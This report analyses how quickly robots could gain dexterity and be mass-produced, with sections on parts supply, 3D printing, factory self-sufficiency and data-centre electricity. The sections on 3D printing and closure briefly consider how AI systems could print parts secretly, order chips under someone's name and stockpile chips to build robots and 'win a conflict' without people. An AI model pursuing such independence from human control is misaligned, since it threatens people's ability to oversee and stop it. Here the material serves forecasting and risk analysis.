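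### Where robots already work alone

Rivière and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, assessed robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, excluding machines that follow a script or are controlled by a human operator. Robots had reached full commercial use in two tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things under water. Two more tasks were in pilot use, and the other ten remained largely in the laboratory. The table shows some of the tasks.

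| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | New settings or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Commercial use | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human for the best arm | Many kinds of object, in a space built for the robot |
| Delivering food | Pilot use | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | A few small zones |
| Folding laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items | About 5 times slower for simple items, 10 or more for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
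| Sorting packages on a belt | Works in the laboratory | 95%, claimed over one hour | About 4 times slower | None shown |
| Inserting keys, earphones or laces | Serious limits | 83% for laces; often low or unclear for the rest | 3 to 5 times slower | None shown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Only fragments attempted | Not measured | None shown |

Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because it requires less precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, which means applying what a robot has learned to new tasks and places. The robot in a demonstration video has usually been trained on that task in that place, so the video is little guide to what it would do elsewhere.

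Rivière and Denain think speed matters less, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But those hours match a person's eight-hour shift only if the robot is no more than 2.5 times slower. A robot four times slower would do five hours' worth of human work. Company figures also need checking. Dyna Robotics says its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at 99.4 percent success and about 60 percent of human speed. But that is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which would be slow for a person unless the fold was elaborate. The company has stronger evidence from commercial work, with over 200,000 towels folded in three months, of which 99 percent passed a quality check.

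Newer results show higher reliability on chosen tasks. Generalist AI says its GEN-1 model can repeat several dexterous tasks hundreds of times in a row with 99 percent reliability. According to The Robot Report, the company concedes that GEN-1 cannot solve every task and that some jobs need more than 99 percent. A robot that packs 360 boxes an hour at 99 percent reliability will fail three or four times an hour. That is tolerable if a person nearby can pick up the box, but much less so if each failure ruins a circuit board. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots failed at about 88 percent of household tasks. Both figures can be right, because a company picks the tasks it shows, while an outside test includes tasks nobody prepared for.

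### The case for touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that the companies building humanoids are collecting the wrong data, because video records nothing of what a hand feels and teleoperation records very little. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect texture, and others detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force.

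Brooks's deeper argument is that machine learning succeeded elsewhere because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the data. Speech recognition systems learned from sound that engineers had first divided into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from telephone research that had already established what a listener needs. Image recognition had cameras and a way of processing neighbouring pixels together, which researchers modelled on the visual system of animals. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch, Brooks says, so engineers do not know which signals to record, let alone how to store them and play them back. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment, but he has also built and sold humanoid robots.

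He describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. This shows how much touch contributes, but she does still light the match. Many robots are also already about four times slower than people.

Part of Brooks's evidence has weakened since he wrote. He cited a list of household tasks that his colleague Holson had designed to be beyond what robots could do. Within months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done most of them with simple grippers and no force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensors, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do. Still, Rivière and Denain put average reliability on these tasks at around 52 percent, and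 the robot had apparently trained on the same locks it opened. They also report that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to push connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, with a claimed 99 percent success rate at human speed. If that is true and the robots pay for themselves, Brooks's ten-year forecast was wrong about at least one narrow job.

Damon Binder, who has written about how fast an automated economy could grow, accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but denies that most work needs a hand that good. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye. Teleoperated robots with simple grippers have loaded dishwashers and folded laundry, so the hardware can do these tasks even when the software can't. Engineers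 can also change the job, for instance by bolting the tool to the robot's arm or adding pins that guide parts into place.

The prosthesis example is good evidence about hands but weaker evidence about robots, because a person with a hook feels its pull in the shoulder and may have spent years learning to use it. Teleoperation is more direct evidence because it involves a robot, but Binder acknowledges that he has seen humanoids do only light work, slowly and clumsily, with no digging or power tools. Redesigning the workplace seems to be his best reply, but it gives up much of the case for humanoids, whose makers promise a machine that can take over a person's job in an unchanged workplace. Brooks could be right about humanoids in kitchens even if robots with crude grippers took over most of the work in a factory.

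### Telling a weak brain from a weak body

When a robot fails to connect a cable, the fault could lie in its policy or in its fingers. Researchers could find out by having the same task done in four ways and comparing success and speed:

1. A worker does it by hand.
2. The same worker wears pincers shaped like the robot's gripper.
3. The worker operates the robot remotely.
4. The robot works alone.

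A large drop between the first and second would mean the gripper is the limit. A drop between the second and third would point to the arm, or to a control link that gives the operator too little sense of touch, and adding touch feedback would show which. If the large drop came between the third and fourth, the hardware would be good enough and the limit would be the AI controlling it. Companies already own the equipment for all four, since they collect data with teleoperation and wearable pincers.

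The precision limit of Xu and colleagues gives an easier way to check whether sensing is the problem. Engineers could fit the curve for a real robot, then add a touch sensor and fit it again. A sharp drop in the limit would mean that it was. But cleaner demonstrations also lowered the limit, so the training data would have to stay the same except for the new sensor's readings.

Neither test would detect a robot body that works well but soon breaks. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and finding out whether that has changed would require running robot hands on real jobs until they fail. Such tests are expensive, which is one reason there are few good ones. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes another problem at RoboArena, a public ranking that relies on volunteers to compare pairs of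 policies. Some teams signed up as judges but often did not finish their assigned comparisons.

### The tasks an automated industry would need

Binder tries to work out what an industry would need if it only had to build more of itself. It would not need laundry or cooking, which take up much of the debate about robots. He takes US data on what each industry buys from the others, replaces human workers with robots and chips, and calculates which industries would have to grow to supply them. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result, while most services nearly disappear. He then breaks the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what workers do, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

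| Kind of task | Share of the labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible to do remotely | About 53% | Software |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Reading instruments and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, cameras and drones |
| Hands-on work in factories | About 16.5% | Arms and simple grippers in a planned space |
| Hands-on work outdoors | About 10.5% | Rugged machines, many of which nobody has built yet |
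| Hands-on installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Mobile robots with roughly human reach |

The last three rows together make up the 33 percent of work that needs movement and dexterity, so by this count most industrial work does not. Automation is also well under way in some of the other categories. Rivière and Denain, for example, report thousands of driverless trucks in mines. But the shares depend on how Binder sorted the tasks, and he says that he did not go through the construction tasks one by one. The calculation also leaves out everything people consume, though as long as some tasks still needed people, the industry would have to feed, house and transport them.

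Two kinds of work in the hands-on third look especially hard. One is making wire harnesses, the branching bundles of cable inside cars and machines. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because wires bend unpredictably and nearly every design is different. The other is work by feel in places that neither a person nor a camera can see, such as fastening a bolt at the back of a cabinet. Brooks's argument applies fully here, since vision can't make up for missing touch. Rivière and Denain's tests also suggest that such work is hard, since no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a computer case by early 2026.

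Repair is hard for robots because each breakdown is different, the space is often cramped, and stuck parts need force. Binder thinks diagnosis would be easy for a capable AI system and that a robot could clamp itself in place to push harder. New equipment could also be built in modules that a robot pulls out and replaces, with the delicate work done later at a bench, as airlines already do with aircraft parts. Modular design would take years to help with today's power stations and chemical plants, which engineers designed for human arms. Binder guesses that an attempt to automate everything now would fail on a few percent of all tasks, which could be enough to hold back growth.

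### From remote work to running a robot

Binder's argument assumes that a capable mind controls the robots. He expects an AGI to be able to run them because remote work already includes operating cranes, flying drones and performing surgery at a distance. An AI system that could do all remote work would need spatial reasoning, physical prediction and fast control, and could learn to use a new machine as people do. This is partly true by the definition of AGI used here, since teleoperating a robot is remote work. It is less clear whether AI systems that master office work will learn to control robots well at about the same time.

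So far, robots have not been able to do the manual work. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested how well general AI models could control several robots, mostly in simulation. When the models had to control a robot arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. None could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The simulator paused while the models thought, so the results look better than they would in real time. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models manage one every few seconds.

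Much of the failure came from the connection between model and robot. When the models guided a pretrained vision-language-action policy instead of moving the arm directly, their success rose steeply. They still did worse than the policy alone, because they overruled it when it was right. But on three new tasks that the policy could not do by itself, some models improved on it, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a significant share. When Mythos Preview moved the arm directly, its success on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent with the addition of a simple pointer that reported which object it was on and how far away that object was. This fits the layered design of current robots, in which a slow model needs only to choose well among movements that a faster model makes.

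In trials with a real four-legged robot, every model failed to walk it once around an office corridor, usually because the model lost track of where the robot was. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door. A human remote worker could easily do either task, so skill at programming and mathematics does not automatically bring spatial sense. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but the improvement was uneven.

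These models are far from doing all remote work, so their failures do not refute Binder. The best argument for his premise may be that an AI system that could do all remote work could do a robotics researcher's job. It would not have to control a robot's joints itself if it could train a policy to do so. Berman and colleagues tested this on a small scale by giving models four hours to train walking and balancing controllers, and the newest models generally produced the best ones. An AGI that arrived tomorrow would therefore probably learn to run factory robots, but it would need time and many real robots to practise on, because simulators simulate object handling poorly.

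## How fast the machines could be made: factories, parts and 3D printing

If AI systems learned tomorrow to do most manual work, they would have very few robots to do it with. Denain and Rivière estimate in a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Factories made far more robots of simpler kinds, but most of the wheeled ones were vacuum cleaners.

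| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–2025 | Price | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | Mostly $50,000 to $500,000, with small models from under $15,000 | Not yet known |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | From about $1,600 | Not yet known |
| Robot arm | 570,000 | 8 years | About $65,000 | About 12 years |
| Wheeled | 33 million | 3.5 years | A few hundred dollars for a vacuum cleaner, $15,000 to $80,000 for a warehouse robot | Several years |
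| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years | From a few hundred dollars | Years in civilian use, often one flight in war |

The arm price is an average from American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026), which reports that US and Canadian firms ordered 28,984 robots worth about $1.89 billion in the first nine months of the year. Installation and programming cost extra. Arms are the only type with a long record in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million and forecasts that yearly installations will rise steadily from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, an increase of about a third.

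### Shipped, announced and at work

Nobody has an exact count of humanoids. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. Counts can differ a lot even for one company. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives the Chinese maker Unitree 4,200 humanoids for 2025, but China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree claimed more than 5,500 in its prospectus.

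The growth is clear whichever count is right. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). In August the firm forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year, about 3.1 times its figure for 2025. At that rate, output doubles roughly every seven months, slightly slower than in the table.

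Few of these robots do work that a factory would otherwise pay a person to do. More than 60 percent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, performances, data collection and research, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival firm's figure of more than 70 percent for industrial and commercial uses. Both could be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, such as robots rented out to dance at shopping centres. In December, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, and attributed most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks.

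Announced capacity is an even worse guide. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant, which makes between 150 and 500. *Physical AI* reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a plan in 2011 to put 1 million robots in its factories by 2014, but had installed only 40,000 by 2016.

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 (eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*) to about $24,000 in the first nine months of 2025 (KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*). Prices could fall further, because Unitree's main businesses had a gross margin of 60 percent in 2025, so the robots cost far less to make than customers pay (Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*, 2026). But many of Unitree's robots are small models for researchers. *Embodied AI*, from MERICS, a German institute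 that studies China, puts the average price of a Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $43,000 to $72,000. It cites a brokerage's estimate that such a robot becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, which is two years' pay for the worker it replaces.

That threshold assumes the robot does as much as the worker. The founder of the humanoid maker UBTECH says humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. If so, the price would have to fall to 80,000 yuan, unless the robot worked twice as many hours as the worker. The robot would also have to last two years without expensive repairs. By the end of September, about two thirds of all the humanoids ever shipped were less than nine months old, so nobody can yet know whether they will last that long.

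### What happened when demand jumped before

Denain and Rivière ask how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion, without robots building robots or a superintelligence directing it. One of their two methods is to look at earlier industries that faced sudden demand. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year.

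| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

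From the cases they consider most comparable, they take a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 and apply it to robots. If output doubles every d months, its yearly multiplier is m = 2^(12/d). A shock that raises the multiplier by a factor a gives

new doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(a × m) months

Four-legged robots double every 10 months, so m is about 2.3. With a at 1.4 the doubling time falls to about 7 months, and with a at 2.2 it falls to about 5. (Denain and Rivière give 5 to 8.)

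In the humanoid scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months. Three years of faster growth would then bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year. The evidence for this range is weak. Of the six industries, only US tanks were growing by more than about a third a year before the shock, whereas the humanoid industry in the scenario is already multiplying its output by 2.5 a year. An industry growing that fast has fewer idle machines and underused suppliers. On the other hand, a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would spend more to produce it.

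### Buildings and the people in them

The other method is to work out what the factories would need. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

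One estimate of the floor space needed to make humanoids is based on RoboFab. Its 70,000 square feet would produce 6,000 humanoids a year if it reached 60 percent of its target, or about 0.09 per square foot. RoboFab makes far fewer than that, but the figure seems plausible because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. At this rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's largest.

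Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 people to build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière note that large plants use labour more efficiently than small ones, but even their upper figure requires each worker to produce about 83 robots a year, roughly four times the 20 that RoboFab plans. Even 800,000 people would be a small share of China's industrial workforce, so the need for workers would probably affect the cost of the expansion more than its speed.

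### Gears, screws and sensors

Most parts of a robot are plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Factories also make tens of billions of bearings a year, though fewer companies make the thin, precise ones used inside a robot's joints.

The tightest supply is in reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot needs a gearbox at each major joint to trade speed for force. An ordinary gearbox has some play between its teeth, and a small wobble at the shoulder becomes a large error at the hand. Robots therefore need precision reducers, with tolerances measured in thousandths of a millimetre. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one fairly simple humanoid:

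| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year if robots took the whole supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Gears for heavily loaded joints, such as the thigh | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducer | Gears that tolerate shocks, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducer | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensor | Measures the twisting force at a joint | 1,250,000 |
| Precise encoder | Measures the angle of a joint | 1,250,000 |
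| Planetary roller screw | Turns a motor's rotation into a strong straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motor | Moves a joint to a commanded position | 4,545,000 |

The figure for planetary reducers, for example, is the supply of 3 million a year divided by 6 per robot. At 6 per robot, the 50,000 humanoids expected for 2026 would already use a tenth of that supply. Makers of robot arms and machine tools also need precision gears, so the real limits are lower than the table shows. More dexterous hands would lower them further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

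Analysts disagree about which part would run out first. *Physical AI* cites financial research that names planetary roller screws, tactile sensors and sensors that measure force in every direction as the only parts that manufacturers cannot yet mass-produce. Reducers are not on that list, perhaps because of differences in robot design, since a humanoid that uses screws to move its legs needs fewer reducers. If so, a shortage of one part would lead engineers to redesign the robot around another, and shortages would limit production less than either list implies.

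A few long-established firms make many of the best parts. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80 percent of the market for its type of precision gear, and Nabtesco and Sumitomo are other major Japanese suppliers. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. China dominates the supply of motors, the rare-earth magnets inside them, batteries and ordinary actuators, and its own gear and screw makers are expanding.

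Expanding production also requires more machines. Morgan Stanley lists precision machining, equipment, skilled labour and the share of parts that pass inspection as remaining difficulties for humanoid makers, according to Mint's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. A firm that wants to make ten times as many screws has to buy thread-grinding machines, which other firms must build, and train people to set them up. All of this is easier than making chips, since gears do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times with one.

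Combining the factories and the parts gives them lower figures for humanoids than the historical cases did. These are yearly rates of production at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Only if things go unusually well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
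| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

If robots had the skill by the end of 2027, there could be millions of humanoids by 2030. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's expectation of millions within years more than Lee's 10 to 20 years, although Lee's figure was for 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. The number of robots in use would eventually depend nearly as much on how long each one lasts as on how fast factories could make them. At 10 million a year, the number would settle at 100 million if each lasted ten years, but at only 20 million if each lasted two. Billions of people do physical work, so in 2030 AI systems would still depend on people for most of it.

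### How much car plants could contribute

The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. A car plant and a robot plant produce similar numbers of machines per square foot, so converting a tenth of that capacity would provide floor space for 8 or 9 million humanoids a year. Car plants also have loading docks, power connections, test equipment and workers who know how to assemble complicated machines. Electric-car makers already buy batteries, cameras and laser sensors that fit robots, and Chinese firms such as XPeng and GAC build humanoids partly from the same parts. Electronics plants could switch much of their circuit-board and sensor assembly to robots even more easily.

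But the presses that stamp car doors can't make reducers, and a converted assembly line would stand idle without reducers. Car makers would also keep some of their plants making cars. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* objects that people would still want cars, and would pay more for them as plants switched to robots.

The 80,000 Hours essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how cheap humanoid robots might become. It starts from 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each and assumes that the cost falls by 20 percent with every doubling of production, as it did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would reduce the cost to roughly $10,000 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car, the essay suggests that $1,000 is eventually possible.

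Unitree's record fits the 20 percent rule closely. The company sold at most about 130 humanoids in 2023 and 2024 combined and more than 5,500 in 2025, so its total sales doubled at least five times. The rule predicts that the price would fall by about 70 percent, and it fell by 72 percent. Some of that drop came from smaller models, so the match is partly luck. The estimate of $10,000 seems reasonable for a simple robot made in the millions. The further drop to $1,000 is much less well supported, because precise gears cost far more per kilogram than car bodies do.

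### Making parts without a production line

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, makes an object by adding material layer by layer from a digital file. It could shorten some of these delays, because one machine can make many different parts without new tools. The main processes suit different materials:

- Extrusion pushes melted plastic through a moving nozzle. Printers cost from a few hundred dollars, but parts are weaker between layers than along them.
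- Resin printing uses light to harden a liquid. It gives fine detail and smooth surfaces, though many resins are brittle.
- Powder bed fusion uses a laser to melt thin layers of nylon or metal powder. It makes strong parts in titanium, steel and nickel alloys, on metal machines that usually cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- Binder jetting glues powder together, and a furnace then fuses it. It is faster than a laser, but the part shrinks in the furnace.
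- Directed energy deposition melts wire or powder as it lands. It can add kilograms of metal an hour and leaves a rough surface.

Printing metal is slow. A powder machine with one laser typically builds about 10 to 30 cubic centimetres an hour, so if the steel bracket for the bottling plant weighed a kilogram, printing it would take between 4 and 13 hours. Someone would then have to cut it from its base, remove the supports, heat it to relieve stress in the metal and probably machine the bolt holes. Printed metal is usually accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, but a bearing seat often has to be accurate to a hundredth.

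The cost of a part depends mainly on how many copies a customer wants. In an example with made-up but realistic prices, 3D printing a small plastic housing for a robot's sensor costs $10 a piece. A machine shop charges $500 to write the program and prepare the clamps, then $15 a piece. A mould for injecting molten plastic costs $20,000, and each housing then costs 50 cents.

| Method | Cost per housing for 10 | Cost per housing for 100,000 |
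|---|---|---|
| Printing | $10 | $10 |
| Machining | $65 | $15 |
| Injection moulding | $2,000 | $0.70 |

Printing is cheaper than moulding for up to about 2,100 housings. Speed also matters at large volumes. If a housing takes two hours to print, 23 printers running day and night would need a year to make 100,000. One moulding machine that makes a housing every 30 seconds would need five weeks.

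Companies therefore print things that are complicated or differ from one customer to the next. GE prints fuel nozzle tips for its LEAP aircraft engine, each as one piece instead of about 20, and had shipped 100,000 by 2021. Align Technology, which makes clear dental braces, prints hundreds of thousands of moulds a day, each for one stage of one patient's treatment. Armies value printing because it can replace a long supply line for spare parts. In 2023 Ukraine was due to receive seven large metal printers from the Australian company SPEE3D to make parts for damaged vehicles.

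Small drones show the strengths and limits of 3D printing. Denain and Rivière report that Ukraine's drone production began in small workshops without ordinary factory equipment and grew to more than 2 million a year. Many workshops print housings and mounts, so they can change a design in a day. But they have bought most of their motors, cameras and chips from elsewhere, especially China.

3D printing removes the wait for moulds and dies. It also reduces the need for a machinist's skill, because the file contains much of what the machinist would have had to work out. This creates a risk of misuse, since people can make restricted objects at home. Manufacturers still need chips, motors, magnets and good bearings, as well as pure, uniform powder or filament from a specialised plant. A metal printer also contains a laser, precise mirrors and control electronics that it cannot print.

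Printing would therefore help a programme of 10 million robots most at the beginning, with prototypes, spare parts, and the clamps and moulds for the production line. It would be more help to a small, secret workshop, which would need few copies of any part and have good reason to avoid suppliers. The AI headquarters that Karnofsky imagines could print its own brackets and casings, but would still have to order motors and chips under someone's name.

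### The parts a factory cannot make for itself

A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can produce without outside supply. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study held in the summer of 1980, examined closure for a factory on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tons. Its solar-powered machines would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and glass, make parts and assemble a second factory within about a year. Each copy could then make another.

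The group thought 90 to 96 percent closure was a reasonable aim. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", named after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. These would be light but hard to manufacture, such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Nobody built the factory, so the figures are engineers' estimates.

RepRap is a real but much simpler machine. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 to design a cheap 3D printer that could make plastic parts for more printers. In 2008 a RepRap printed a full set of its own printable parts, which people assembled by hand into a working copy. Not counting nuts and bolts, these were about half the machine's parts by number, and they were the easy ones to make, mostly brackets and connectors. People bought the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and heating elements.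 The project's free designs helped make home printers cheap, but RepRap spread mostly because people could buy the missing parts from ordinary shops.

The last few percent matter so much because outside supply can stop growing while the factory keeps doubling. Suppose a 100-ton factory with 96 percent closure doubles every year, and rockets can deliver at most 100 tons of vitamin parts a year. The factory needs 4 tons in its first year, then 8, 16, 32 and 64. In the sixth year it would need 128 tons and cannot get them. From then on it can add only

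100 / (1 − 0.96) = 2,500 tons a year

however many machines it already has, so the growth stops being exponential. With 99 percent closure the doubling lasts seven years instead of five, and the limit afterwards is 10,000 tons a year. At 100 percent closure this limit disappears, though others, such as energy, would remain.

Full closure is harder to reach than one might expect from the small percentages. To make its own chips, a factory would need a chip plant, which needs pure gases, special lenses and thousands of other things that the factory does not make. Adding the plant could therefore lower closure at first. The human economy makes everything it uses, so its closure is complete, but only because it is enormous and includes billions of people.

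However, vitamin parts that weigh little are easy to store. If the chips in a humanoid weigh 100 grams, a ton of chips is enough for 10,000 robots. AI systems that controlled a large stock could keep making robots for years without a chip plant, as long as they could make or store everything else. Closure well below 100 percent might therefore be enough to win a conflict, though not to survive indefinitely without people.

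Rising closure would show up in what factories buy. A robot maker could publish the number, weight and cost of the outside inputs for each robot, along with the hours of human labour. All of these measures are needed, because RepRap made about half of its own parts by number but nearly none of the difficult ones. If Chinese makers replaced the German and Japanese screws, China's closure would rise, but its dependence on workers might not change. A better test would be to give a group of factories a fixed stock of chips, then stop all other deliveries and keep people out for a year. Observers could then see whether the machines could replace their own worn gears, bearings and grinding wheels, and which missing part stopped them first.

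## Energy, chips and raw materials

Factories that made all their own gears, bearings and screws would still need electricity, chips and metal. The availability of each depends on how much exists, how fast producers can supply it and who can obtain it. So far, slow supply and blocked access have held AI back far more than any lack of the resource itself. For example, there may be plenty of copper in the ground but too few mines to dig it up, or a Chinese refinery may have gallium ready to ship but no licence to export it.

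### Electricity for data centres

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity and are projected to still do so in 2030. They consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billион kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.5 percent of the 32,402 TWh that power stations generated that year, as reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The IEA's newest projection, from November 2026, is that data centres will consume 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Its April projection was 950 TWh. Both projections imply growth of about 100 TWh a year, while Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge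 through 2030* puts the expected growth in all electricity demand at roughly 1,100 TWh a year.

These projections could be far off. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and people are using them more.

AI data centres strain electricity grids because their demand grows quickly and is concentrated in a few places. The IEA tracks 93 data centres built specially for AI. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, reaching 17 gigawatts (GW) in September 2026. Once complete, they would draw about 50 GW. That averages just over half a gigawatt each, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the local grids can support even at their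 peak, and the IEA does not expect them to build all of it.

A developer who has the money and the land still has to wait for equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives these times:

| What the builder needs | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| Transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and the site | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places |
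| New chip factory | About 2 years |

So it can take longer to connect a data centre to the grid than to build the factory that makes its chips.

Many American developers want to avoid the grid queue by generating power on site. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 47 GW of planned US gas projects of this kind, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of them. A data centre that depends on its own turbines has to install 30 to 70 percent extra capacity to keep running during repairs and handle a load that can swing by more than half within a second. Its developer also has to wait in the same five-year queue for turbines, which grew longer as orders rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA thinks on-site gas might supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. Technology companies are also buying batteries to smooth the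 swings and signing contracts with existing nuclear plants.

Governments and neighbours can stop a data centre project even if it has all its equipment. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 data centres worth $98 billion. Singapore stopped accepting new ones in 2019, and when it reopened applications it offered only 200 megawatts in total. War can stop projects more abruptly. The conflict in the Middle East has disrupted fuel shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and combatants have attacked data centres.

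### What one gigawatt could run

Binder's essay *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts (kW) and a humanoid robot about 1 kW. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it could run

1,000,000 / 12 ≈ 83,000 servers

or

1,000,000 / 1 = 1 million robots

The robot figure is probably too high for light assembly and too low for a machine that digs trenches. It also covers only the body, because Binder puts the robot's AI in a data centre.

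How much work the servers could do is much harder to say. Binder starts from an estimate that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2020, which is that 1 petaFLOP per second (10^15 arithmetic operations) is plausibly enough computing to match a human brain. The server delivers about 30. But people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one full-time worker takes

2,000 / 8,760 × 1 ≈ 0.23 petaFLOP per second

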